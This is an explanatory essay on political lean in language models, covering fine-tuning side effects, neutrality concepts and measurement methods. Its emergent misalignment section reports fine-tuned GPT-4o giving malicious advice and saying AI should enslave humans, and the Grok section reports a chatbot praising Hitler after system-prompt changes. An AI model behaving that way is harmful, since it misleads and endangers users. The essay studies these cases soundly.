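One possible explanation is that left-leaning statements on some subjects were more accurate. The left lean was strong on climate and energy, where many disputes are about facts. But it was also strong on labour unions, and the models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes. Much of the debate on unions and taxes is about fairness, which a collection of scientific facts does not cover. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5 wrote better statements for one side. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause, and they tested reward models rather than finished chatbots.

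Later work only partly supports the result. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared chat models with the versions that had learned only to predict text. The earlier versions scored near zero for political bias, and post-training moved them to the left. This doesn't show that training for truthfulness caused the shift, since post-training also rewards helpfulness and caution. The paper also found that size made little difference among open chat models. Comparisons by size can mislead, though, because a small model can look moderate when it is guessing. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the smallest Gemma 3 model landed near the political centre, but its answers to individual questions were no better than chance at matching the views it had been told to adopt.

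In a closer follow-up, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety, among other experiments. On a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous), the model's answers about religion moved 0.12 towards the scientific end. Its answers to control questions, which had nothing to do with science, moved 0.27 in the same direction, so much of the change may have been in tone. Training on plain facts can clearly affect answers on other subjects, but how much it contributes to the political lean of current chatbots remains unknown.

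### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In the best-known example, which did not involve party politics, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the answers did not mention. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open questions, while the original model never did.

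In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and most of the bad behaviour disappeared, so insecure code alone was not the cause. One explanation, set out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), is that the examples serve as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious in general, and training moves the model towards that sort of author on every subject.

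To test the idea, the same work identified a pattern of internal activity that was common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data and was present in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are encouraging for the separation thesis because they suggest that engineers could sometimes find how the effects of training spread and block them from spreading.

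Other researchers are less sure what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods but its cause as contested. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the pace of training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, and found no strong examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. Differences in the length of the answers explained most of the apparent cure when a handful of good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. If the effect is that fragile, it is weaker evidence that training installs a new character. But the finding does not support separating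 value choices from engineering choices, because the length of training examples looks purely technical and here it changed how the model treated people.

Graham and colleagues show that fine-tuning on ordinary political content about one subject can also shift a model's answers on others. They wrote 200 questions about economics and used another model to generate answers from a free-market or a left-leaning standpoint, in dry academic prose that never mentioned a party or politician. All the examples passed OpenAI's moderation checks. After fine-tuning on either set, GPT-4.1 gave different answers about criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the examples didn't cover. On a scale of 0 to 1, the free-market version moved an average of 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning version 0.168 to the left. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning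 version produced an argument that redistributing power typically takes violence or a credible threat of it.

The effect also appeared with data that a business might use. Fifty answers in the style of a human resources consultant, written with attention to diversity and to the affected employee, moved the model 0.152 to the left on other subjects. Examples on topics such as portfolios and pricing produced a shift about three quarters as large as the academic economics examples did. Scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point, so a customer who checked only for general competence would not have noticed the change. Even the "balanced" economics answers left the model to the right of where it began. Either those answers or the original model had a slant, and the experiment does not show which.

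An AI judge produced the main scores, although three other judges gave nearly identical results. On a survey-question test with no judge, the shifts went in the expected directions but were small. The effect on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, was also smaller, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general training data, the leftward shift fell by about half, and the rightward shift remained statistically significant in only two of ten subject areas.

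The direction of the spread is also hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one model to support teams from coastal areas and another to support southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. On nine political questions chosen in advance, the two models mostly gave similar answers and showed no clear lean, but both occasionally gave answers far from the original model's. A customer could plan for a side effect with a known direction, but in this case neither the customer nor the builder would have known what to look for.

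### Grok in July 2025

Value choices may be hard to separate from engineering choices even in a system prompt, which does not change the model's weights. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over a weekend in early July, Musk's company xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. According to Fortune (2025), xAI also instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on the social network X. xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day.

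xAI later gave a somewhat different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update late on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. After experiments with the wording, xAI blamed three of them. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company also said, in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

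If xAI is right, a few lines of text caused the trouble, and the company found and removed them without retraining the model. That would partly support the separation thesis. Tests by the New York Times also lend it some support. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. A version sold to businesses without these prompts gave more neutral answers overall.

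But xAI's control was far from exact. By 11 July, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), the updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. If the company wanted a general move to the right, it got one only on economics and government.

According to xAI, no one at the company wrote an instruction telling Grok to praise Hitler. Two of the three instructions it blamed were about Grok's manner. A product designer could easily write "keep it engaging" without suspecting that it was a value choice, but in a thread full of extremist posts, Grok followed that instruction by joining in. The effect of such a phrase depends on what the model learned in training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that part of Grok's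 training data came from posts on X, and that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

The incident is a flawed experiment because the instruction that reporters noticed and the old instructions that xAI blamed were in use at about the same time, and only xAI could test them separately. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. The prompts also kept changing, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents further edits on 12 and 15 July. Outsiders therefore have to take the details of xAI's diagnosis on trust.

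### Attempts at a clean change

A clean change to a model's political lean would leave everything else about the model the same. Probably the most successful attempt so far is *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, in which Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model, Qwen3-14B, for giving full answers on both sides of political disputes and for describing disputed topics without favouring either side. About 1,000 training prompts were enough to raise the model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's published paired-prompt test, which uses quite different wording. On the paper's own test, the score for balanced framing rose from 21% to 62% and the score for helpfulness from 52% to 95%.

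The training also changed things it had not targeted. The model's choices between policy proposals for the United States moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that puts Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. In forced choices about saving lives, the original model's answers implied very unequal values for people of different races, typically differing by a factor of about 38 relative to white people. After training, the typical factor was about 3. Few people would object to that change, but Phan and colleagues had not trained for it and found it only because they checked. Graham and colleagues also found that the effects of training spread beyond its target, though with a less welcome result.

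This method requires its users to make value choices too. For each topic, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the reward was highest for an answer midway between them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if these reference answers are slanted, the trained model will treat the slant as balance.

Prompting Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness made its answers more alike partly by making them less useful. Its score for balanced framing rose from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64% to 52%, which left the average almost unchanged.

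Other researchers have studied models' internal components. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on single topics such as race or the economy and confirmed that their answers on other topics shifted too. They traced this spread to a group of neurons, the small computing units of the network, that affected political answers on every topic. Freezing that group, about 5% of the neurons they examined, reduced the spread by only 20% on average, without weakening the intended change. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted models towards a chosen ideology in several languages by adjusting selected components while the models were running, without retraining them.

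Together these results show that developers can shift a model's political lean a long way, with few resources, in whichever direction they choose, but not that they can do so without changing anything else about the model.

### Which layers separate well

Value choices can be almost fully separated from engineering choices in a usage policy, since a lawyer who knows nothing about training can draft one, though no layer of a model's behaviour allows complete separation. The parties may later disagree about what a clause means, but they can argue about it in words both understand.

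The choice of a filter's threshold also separates well from the engineering if the supplier exposes the score and the customer states how it weighs wrongly blocking something against wrongly letting it through. The scores do not separate well, because they contain the labellers' judgements. A customer concerned about those judgements could ask for the labelling instructions and a sample of doubtful cases, from which it would learn more than from an overall accuracy figure.

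How easily a system prompt's effect can be checked depends largely on the instruction. Someone at the benefits agency can check whether the chatbot answers only from the handbook and gives the right telephone number. The effect of words that describe a character or an attitude, such as "engaging" or "politically incorrect", depends far more on the model's training, and the person who wrote them may discover it only after the public has seen the results. Prompts are quick to correct, and their effects also seem to spread less to other subjects than the effects of training do. When Graham and colleagues put five of their free-market examples into a prompt instead of fine-tuning on the full set, the model's answers on economics moved nearly as far, but most of the shift on other subjects disappeared.

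A legislature or a panel of citizens could write a behaviour specification without knowing how to train a model, but the developer would still have to make many of the choices described above when training a model to follow it.

Of the layers a customer might hope to influence, post-training is therefore the one where the thesis is weakest. The same is true of fine-tuning by a contractor. A firm that trains the benefits chatbot on the agency's old correspondence may also change how the chatbot answers questions about crime or immigration, and tests of its knowledge of benefits would not reveal the change. As a simple precaution, Graham and colleagues suggest putting a few of the examples into a prompt before training to see how the model's answers on other subjects change. This check can miss some changes, so the firm would still need to test the finished model on topics it never meant to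 affect.

Value choices can hardly be separated from engineering choices in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Nobody can specify in advance every association the model should form from so much text, including what it should take "engaging" to mean.

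## What it could mean for a model to be politically neutral

A buyer who cannot specify every association a model should form may instead ask for a neutral model. "Neutral" has several meanings, and on some questions a model that is neutral in one sense cannot be neutral in another. Choosing between these meanings is a value choice, and often a political one.

### Neutrality in political philosophy

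Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state should favour any conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) sets out the usual ways a state can be neutral between these conceptions. A policy violates neutrality of aim if the state adopts it to make one conception more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if the state's fundamental reason for it includes a judgement about the value of a particular conception. It violates neutrality of effect if it makes one conception more or less successful and the state does nothing to change its rivals' success to the same degree. Success here means how many people hold a conception and how easily they can live by it, a definition Patten adapts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory of justice,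 but not neutrality of effect.

Patten's definitions also apply to language models if we put the developer in the place of the state. Suppose a developer trains its chatbot to argue harder for whichever side of the abortion debate is behind in the polls, because it thinks a close debate is healthy. The developer is trying to help one side, which violates neutrality of aim, but its justification is neutral because it has not judged that side to be better. Now suppose it trains the chatbot to praise the majority's view because agreeable products sell. The developer is trying to make money, not to win support for that view, and has no opinion on abortion. Its aim and justification are then both neutral, although the chatbot's answers clearly take a side. Patten raises the same problem about a government that establishes an official church only to strengthen its own authority.

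Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault, because almost nothing satisfies it. Patten, following Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), observes that even basic liberties make boring and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain, since people are free to leave them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that defenders of state neutrality usually mention this version only to set it aside. It would be a strange goal for a chatbot too. If a fair summary of the abortion debate moved six readers in a hundred towards one side and two towards the other, the developer could equalise the effect only by making the more persuasive case worse.

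Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, requires equal help rather than equal results. A council that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket players alike, even if there are never enough cricket players for a game.

### Neutral answers

Users cannot see a developer's aims or reasons, so most proposals for language models concern the answers themselves. Five are common:

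- Silence: the model declines to discuss contested matters.
- Equal space: the model gives each side the same room within an answer.
- Even-handedness: the model gives requests from opposing political sides answers of equal quality, depth and willingness.
- The midpoint of public opinion: the model takes the median position in a poll, or one halfway between the sides.
- Accuracy: the model states what the evidence supports, whichever side it favours.

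A model is even-handed if it writes a strong essay against abortion for one user and an equally strong essay defending it for another, even if neither essay presents the other side. Even-handedness is the closest of the five to Patten's neutrality of treatment.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose another sense of neutrality, maximum equal approval, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer gets from people on each side of an issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. A refusal might displease both sides equally, but it would be discarded if another answer pleased both sides more.

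Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues. The conservative side gave answers written from a conservative standpoint an average approval score of 0.74, and the liberal side gave them 0.48. Liberal answers scored 0.47 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals. Answers with one short paragraph for each side scored 0.68 and 0.69, about 0.06 lower than each side scored answers that presented only its own case. Equal space therefore often coincides with equal approval, but not always. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answers than for the conservative ones. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

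### Five hard questions

The table applies each sense of neutrality to the same five questions. Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes about values, so it does not cover the first two questions.

| Sense | Who won the 2020 US election? | What causes recent warming? | Is abortion wrong? | Is a trans woman a woman? | Is Taiwan a country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Any answer not meant to help a party | Any answer not meant to help or hurt a climate policy | Any answer not meant to help a side | Any answer not meant to help a side | Any answer not meant to help Taipei or Beijing |
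| Justification | Biden, because of the count | Human activity, because of the evidence | No verdict that rests on one side's moral view | No definition picked because one side's values are better | No verdict picked because one government is better |
| Effect | Whatever leaves the parties' relative support unchanged | Whatever leaves support for climate policies unchanged | Whatever moves equal numbers each way | Whatever moves equal numbers each way | Whatever moves equal numbers each way |
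| Silence | No answer, if the result counts as contested | No answer, if the cause counts as contested | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Equal space | The certified result and the fraud claims at equal length | Human and natural causes at equal length | Both moral cases at equal length | Both definitions at equal length | Both governments' cases at equal length |
| Even-handedness | Equal help for users who defend and who dispute the result | Equal help for users who accept and who doubt human causes | Equally good essays for either side | Equally good essays for either side | Equally good essays for either side |
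| Midpoint | Whatever the median respondent believes | Whatever the median respondent believes | "Sometimes" | Depends on the country polled | Depends on whether the poll is in Taipei or Beijing |
| Accuracy | Biden | Human activity, chiefly burning fossil fuels | Relevant facts, no verdict | Facts about biology, law and usage; a verdict only under a stated definition | Facts about government and recognition; a verdict only under a stated definition |
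| Equal approval | Not covered | Not covered | The answer both sides approve of most, about equally | The answer both sides approve of most, about equally | The answer both sides approve of most, about equally |

The question of who won the 2020 election shows the conflicts most clearly. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, every state certified its result, and courts rejected dozens of lawsuits. Accuracy requires a model to state that Biden won, silence requires it not to answer, and equal space requires it to give the fraud claims as many words as the count, so no single answer can meet all three requirements. Taking the midpoint of public opinion produces an accurate answer only if the public is accurate. If 65 of every 100 people polled think Biden won, the median respondent is right, but if the poll covers a district where most people think he lost, the model would give the wrong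 answer.

Even-handedness and accuracy also conflict when users ask for persuasive essays. Suppose one user wants an essay arguing that the election was fair and another wants one arguing that it was stolen. A model that writes both equally well produces effective misinformation, while a model that adds corrections only to the second is accurate but not even-handed.

Wikipedia's editors deal with this by giving views space in proportion to their standing rather than equal space. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares Wikipedia with an AI-written rival, turns this principle into eight conditions, including proportionate coverage of significant viewpoints and no exaggeration of fringe ones. The fraud claims in the example above would get little or no space if proportion means weight among election officials and courts, but about a third of the article if it means the share of the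 public that believes them.

Accuracy can't settle whether abortion is wrong, because a model can describe fetal development and the law correctly without reaching a verdict. The midpoint answer, that abortion is wrong in some cases, is itself a moral position, and people who think abortion is always wrong or never wrong both reject it. A model that treats these views even-handedly avoids taking such a position.

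### Which questions count as factual

Public controversy alone doesn't make a question one of values. People who believe the 2020 US presidential election was stolen usually agree that who won is a question of fact, but they dispute the evidence. The cause of global warming is also a question of fact, although what governments should do about it is not. If a developer treated every controversial question as one of values, any sufficiently loud group could get the model to present a fact as an opinion.

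People who disagree about whether trans women are women also disagree about what kind of question it is. Many people hold that "woman" refers to biological sex, so biology settles the answer. Many others hold that the word also refers to gender identity or to living as a woman, and some doctors, dictionaries and laws use it that way. The two sides could agree on every fact about a particular person's body and life and still disagree about whether to call that person a woman. Each side may therefore think that an answer presenting both definitions evades an obvious truth. Laws also differ. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "woman" in the Equality Act means a biological woman, while Spain lets people change their legal sex by declaration.

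Whether Taiwan is a country also depends on the definition. Taiwan has a population, a territory, an elected government and its own army, which gives it a good claim under the traditional legal criteria for a state. But only about a dozen governments formally recognise it, and it has no seat at the United Nations, so its claim is weak if a country needs general recognition. Beijing treats Taiwan's status as part of China as settled fact, and many people in Taiwan find it equally obvious that they live in a country. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the question, so a model may also treat the same dispute differently in different languages.

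Some philosophers who think that a state may promote good ways of living still accept a limited form of neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a principle that requires the state to be neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank. A developer could likewise ask a model to be neutral only where evidence and argument don't favour one answer. Accuracy and equal space would then no longer conflict, because they would apply to different questions. However, someone would first have to decide which questions reason can settle, and the political dispute would move to that decision.

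Recent attempts to write working standards have the same structure. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that senior experts, asked in interviews how to judge neutrality, converged on a flowchart. The flowchart first sorts a prompt by type, then applies that type's editorial rules to judge whether the answer is approximately neutral. Two developers with identical rules could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer about trans women if they sorted the question differently.

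### What AI companies promise

Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude, rightly, as fair and trustworthy. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, offer its opinions only when asked, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and stay accurate on sensitive topics. It should also make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic illustrates this with the "Ideological Turing Test", which a model passes if it can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

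This standard combines silence about the model's own views with equal space, even-handedness and accuracy. Under its rule for choosing between them, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. For warming, the relevant consensus is that of scientists, so the rule gives a clear answer. For moral questions, it is less clear whose consensus counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia article raises a related objection to neutrality based on social consensus: a state that promotes a religion nearly everyone accepts does not look neutral. A model that gives only one view on a moral question because nearly everyone shares it is open to the same objection, although few people would want it to do anything else on a question such as whether slavery was wrong.

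OpenAI's term for political neutrality is "objectivity". Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* mentions personal opinions, lopsided coverage and emotionally charged language as three common faults in its models' answers. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 specification, under which models should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both rules are user-level defaults, so people can change them. OpenAI defends its order of authority, even where some people might dislike the result, by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Anthropic likewise says that Claude should generally accommodate firms that build on it and want different political defaults. Neither company therefore promises that every chatbot built on its models will be neutral, and an agency that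 wants neutrality also has to check the instructions its contractor adds.

Both companies have attracted suspicion over their wording. In January 2025 OpenAI removed a statement that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from an economic policy document. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), the company said it was streamlining the text and that objectivity remained a goal. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States, citing training that rewards lines about the importance of traditional values. Anthropic could reply that a model which represents conservative views badly is not even-handed, whoever is in power. The criticism and this defence could both be right, since one is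 about the company's aim and the other is about how the model treats users.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral. They first observe that neutrality itself expresses values such as tolerance and civility. One answer comes from Patten, who holds that a state can be neutral between two parties even if its reason for being neutral is partial. The United States, for example, might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway only to keep Sweden's friendship. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Charles Larmore's similar distinction. Larmore reads John Stuart Mill's principles as neutral between ways of life, although Mill's reason for them, the value of individuality, is controversial. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some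 forms of neutrality may be possible on this basis.

Patten's answer leaves out people who reject the underlying values, and Patten accepts that a state has no reason to be neutral towards views that deny others the chance to live as they choose. A developer who follows this reasoning must decide which views those are, and people will reasonably disagree about some of them.

Fisher and colleagues also point out that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political views too. This is a good objection to defining neutrality as the midpoint of public opinion, but not to defining it as even-handedness, which does not place the model on the spectrum.

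Another premise is that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a refusal that keeps members of a minority from learning their rights. This is a serious objection to silence, but as an argument against neutrality in general it assumes that neutrality should be judged by its effects, which most defenders of neutrality deny. The premise also isn't always true. A popular government that wants voters to hear about its record may lose more from a chatbot's silence than the opposition does.

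They add that nobody can establish whether a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. But a decision can be neutral even if nobody can prove it, and some senses of neutrality are easier to check than others. For example, anyone can compare two essays, and Stray and colleagues measured approval with a survey.

The technical premises are that training data and raters carry biases, and that a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer. Biased data and raters help explain why current models lean politically, but Fisher and colleagues themselves call removing the bias an unsolved research challenge, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. The consistency training by Phan and colleagues, described earlier, removed much of the measured unevenness in one model. Variation between answers is harder to eliminate,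 because a text that sets out both sides has to put one first. A developer can vary the order so that each side comes first half the time, but any one reader still sees only one order.

A model could still be very nearly neutral in one chosen sense, but it cannot be neutral in every sense, because the senses require incompatible answers to the same question. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point when they say that what looks neutral from one perspective may look biased from another.

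### Settling for an approximation

Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Frustrates users; biased if it refuses one side more often |
| Avoidance | The model offers a related fact instead of an answer | May confuse people, or seem to endorse the fact |
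| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Long answers; weak views may look strong |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users, and comparable topics, alike | No tailoring to the person |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own lean | Reinforces what people already think |
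| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leans | The leans remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leans compete | Contradictory answers; room for unsafe models |

They rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. None does well on all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control. Its formal condition is M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M gives roughly the same answer to a question x whether it has information K or L about the user. For example, someone who asks where to register to vote should get equally good help in a liberal state and a conservative one.

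Under reasonable pluralism, someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues gave several models statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and expected direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) instead presented several views 68.8% of the time. The model may have been too cautious, or the researchers may have treated some questions as settled that other people consider open.

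The idea of approximation is useful once a developer has chosen a sense of neutrality, because the developer can then ask how far the model falls short and try to narrow the gap. It helps less with choosing a sense, because "more neutral" has no clear meaning until the developer says which scale it is using. Uniform neutrality requires the model to ignore who is asking, while reflective neutrality requires it to adapt to that person, so a developer that moves closer to one moves away from the other. Similarly, a model that refuses more questions about elections becomes more silent and less informative.

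### Several openly partial models

Neutrality through diversity means offering models with different political leanings instead of trying to make any single model neutral. It resembles the press, in which readers can compare newspapers with known leanings, and Fisher and colleagues connect it with Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 argument that ideas should compete. People who want a conservative or a socialist assistant could have one, and no company would have to find an answer about abortion that suits everyone. Users would need to know each model's leanings, so Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that lists them by subject, along with their likely sources, such as the training data and the raters.

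Their formal condition for diversity is that the variance of the models' answers exceeds some threshold. Variance alone is a poor test. Suppose ten models each get a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If nine score −1 and one scores +1, the variance is 0.36. If five score −0.5 and five score +0.5, the variance is 0.25, even though the second group is evenly divided between left and right. A better test would also include the average score and the number of people who use each model.

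Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everyone trusts than a separate trusted source for each hostile group, because they worry that people will stop sharing a common body of information. The small loss of approval in their survey suggests that many partisans might accept a balanced model, although rating an answer in a survey is different from choosing a product to use every day. Labels may not protect people from influence, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can sway political decisions even when users know about the bias.

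The two proposals are partly compatible. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy and ask only that some widely used models be broadly trusted. They also suggest that a model might openly hold a view and still earn trust on both sides, as some mediators with close ties to a conflict do.

Diversity offers much less to people who cannot choose their model, such as visitors to the benefits website.

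## How political lean in a model is measured

Political lean is a systematic tendency to favour one political side, either in the positions a model takes or in the help it gives. An agency that wants a neutral chatbot for its visitors has to measure this lean in each candidate model, but no standard instrument exists for doing so. In the newsletter essay *AI’s Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall observed that the Trump administration had demanded AI free from ideological bias but had not yet offered guidance on how to define or measure that bias. The available methods differ in what testers ask, who grades the answers and what the resulting number means, and each fits some senses of neutrality better than others.

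| Method | What testers ask | Who or what grades | What the number means | Closest sense of neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agree or disagree with political statements | A scoring key | A position on one or two axes | Midpoint |
| Opinion survey | Multiple-choice questions from polls | Comparison with people's answers | Distance from the views of a population | Midpoint |
| User ratings | Open political questions | Members of the public | Perceived slant | Equal approval |
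| Slanted questions | One topic from five political angles | An AI model with a list of faults | Amount of bias, from 0 to 1 | Accuracy and equal space |
| Paired prompts | Matching requests from opposing sides | An AI model comparing two answers | Share of pairs with similarly helpful answers | Even-handedness |
| State narratives | Questions on which a government promotes false claims | Comparison with a list of those claims | Share of the claims that the answers echo | Accuracy |

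### Questionnaires and opinion polls

Researchers use the Political Compass Test more than any other questionnaire. As *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 statements, and the answers give a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The test costs little to run, and results for all models can be plotted on the same chart.

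A chatbot asked whether it agrees with a political statement may discuss it instead of choosing an answer, so testers usually instruct it to pick an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* and found that most studies forced the choice. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also varied with the method of forcing and the paraphrasing of the statements, and changed again when the models could write freely. The freely written answers are the ones that matter to a buyer, because users seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a survey.

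Forced choice can also make a slight tendency look like a firm ideology. Suppose a model gives the left-leaning option a 55% probability on each of ten economic statements. If the tester always records the more probable option, the model scores ten out of ten for the left, the same as a committed socialist would.

Newer models show the same sensitivity as those of 2024. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave eight models the compass test in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of settings such as the instructions, answer format and order of the options. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected a model's position. Averaged over the combinations, most of the models still leaned left and libertarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the test by citing 2024 work that found models leaned the same way across a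 range of questionnaires. The direction of a model's lean therefore seems fairly reliable, but its exact coordinates depend heavily on how the tester asks the questions.

A 2026 forum discussion, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, mentions a tracker of compass-style scores in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the farthest left of all models on both axes, while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. One comment argues that forced agreement brings out latent tendencies, but that a model's ability to compensate for them determines how it treats users. By this argument, a model could lean clearly to one side on the questionnaire and still write a fair summary of a tax debate.

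Comparing a model's answers with opinion polls avoids the need for a scoring key that defines the political centre. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used questions from American public opinion surveys, for which experts had already chosen the topics and pollsters had collected people's answers. It compared the full distribution of the public's answers with the model's probabilities for each answer. Suppose 30% of the public want less spending on a programme, 40% want the same and 30% want more, while the model's probabilities are 10%, 30% and 60%. To make the public's distribution match the model's, 20% of the answers must move from "less" to "the same" and 30% from "the same" to "more", an average of 0.5 steps per answer. The largest possible average is two steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Repeating the calculation separately with Democrats' and Republicans'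 answers gives a measure of lean.

By this kind of measure, the opinions of the models of the time differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change differ from each other. But the method still relies on multiple-choice questions, and to score perfectly a model would have to reproduce the public's errors along with its opinions.

### Ratings by ordinary users

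Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. Respondents compared the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names. According to the study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the questions.

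Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. It also reports that a simple instruction to be neutral made models seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans. With the instruction, the models' answers were more ambivalent, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

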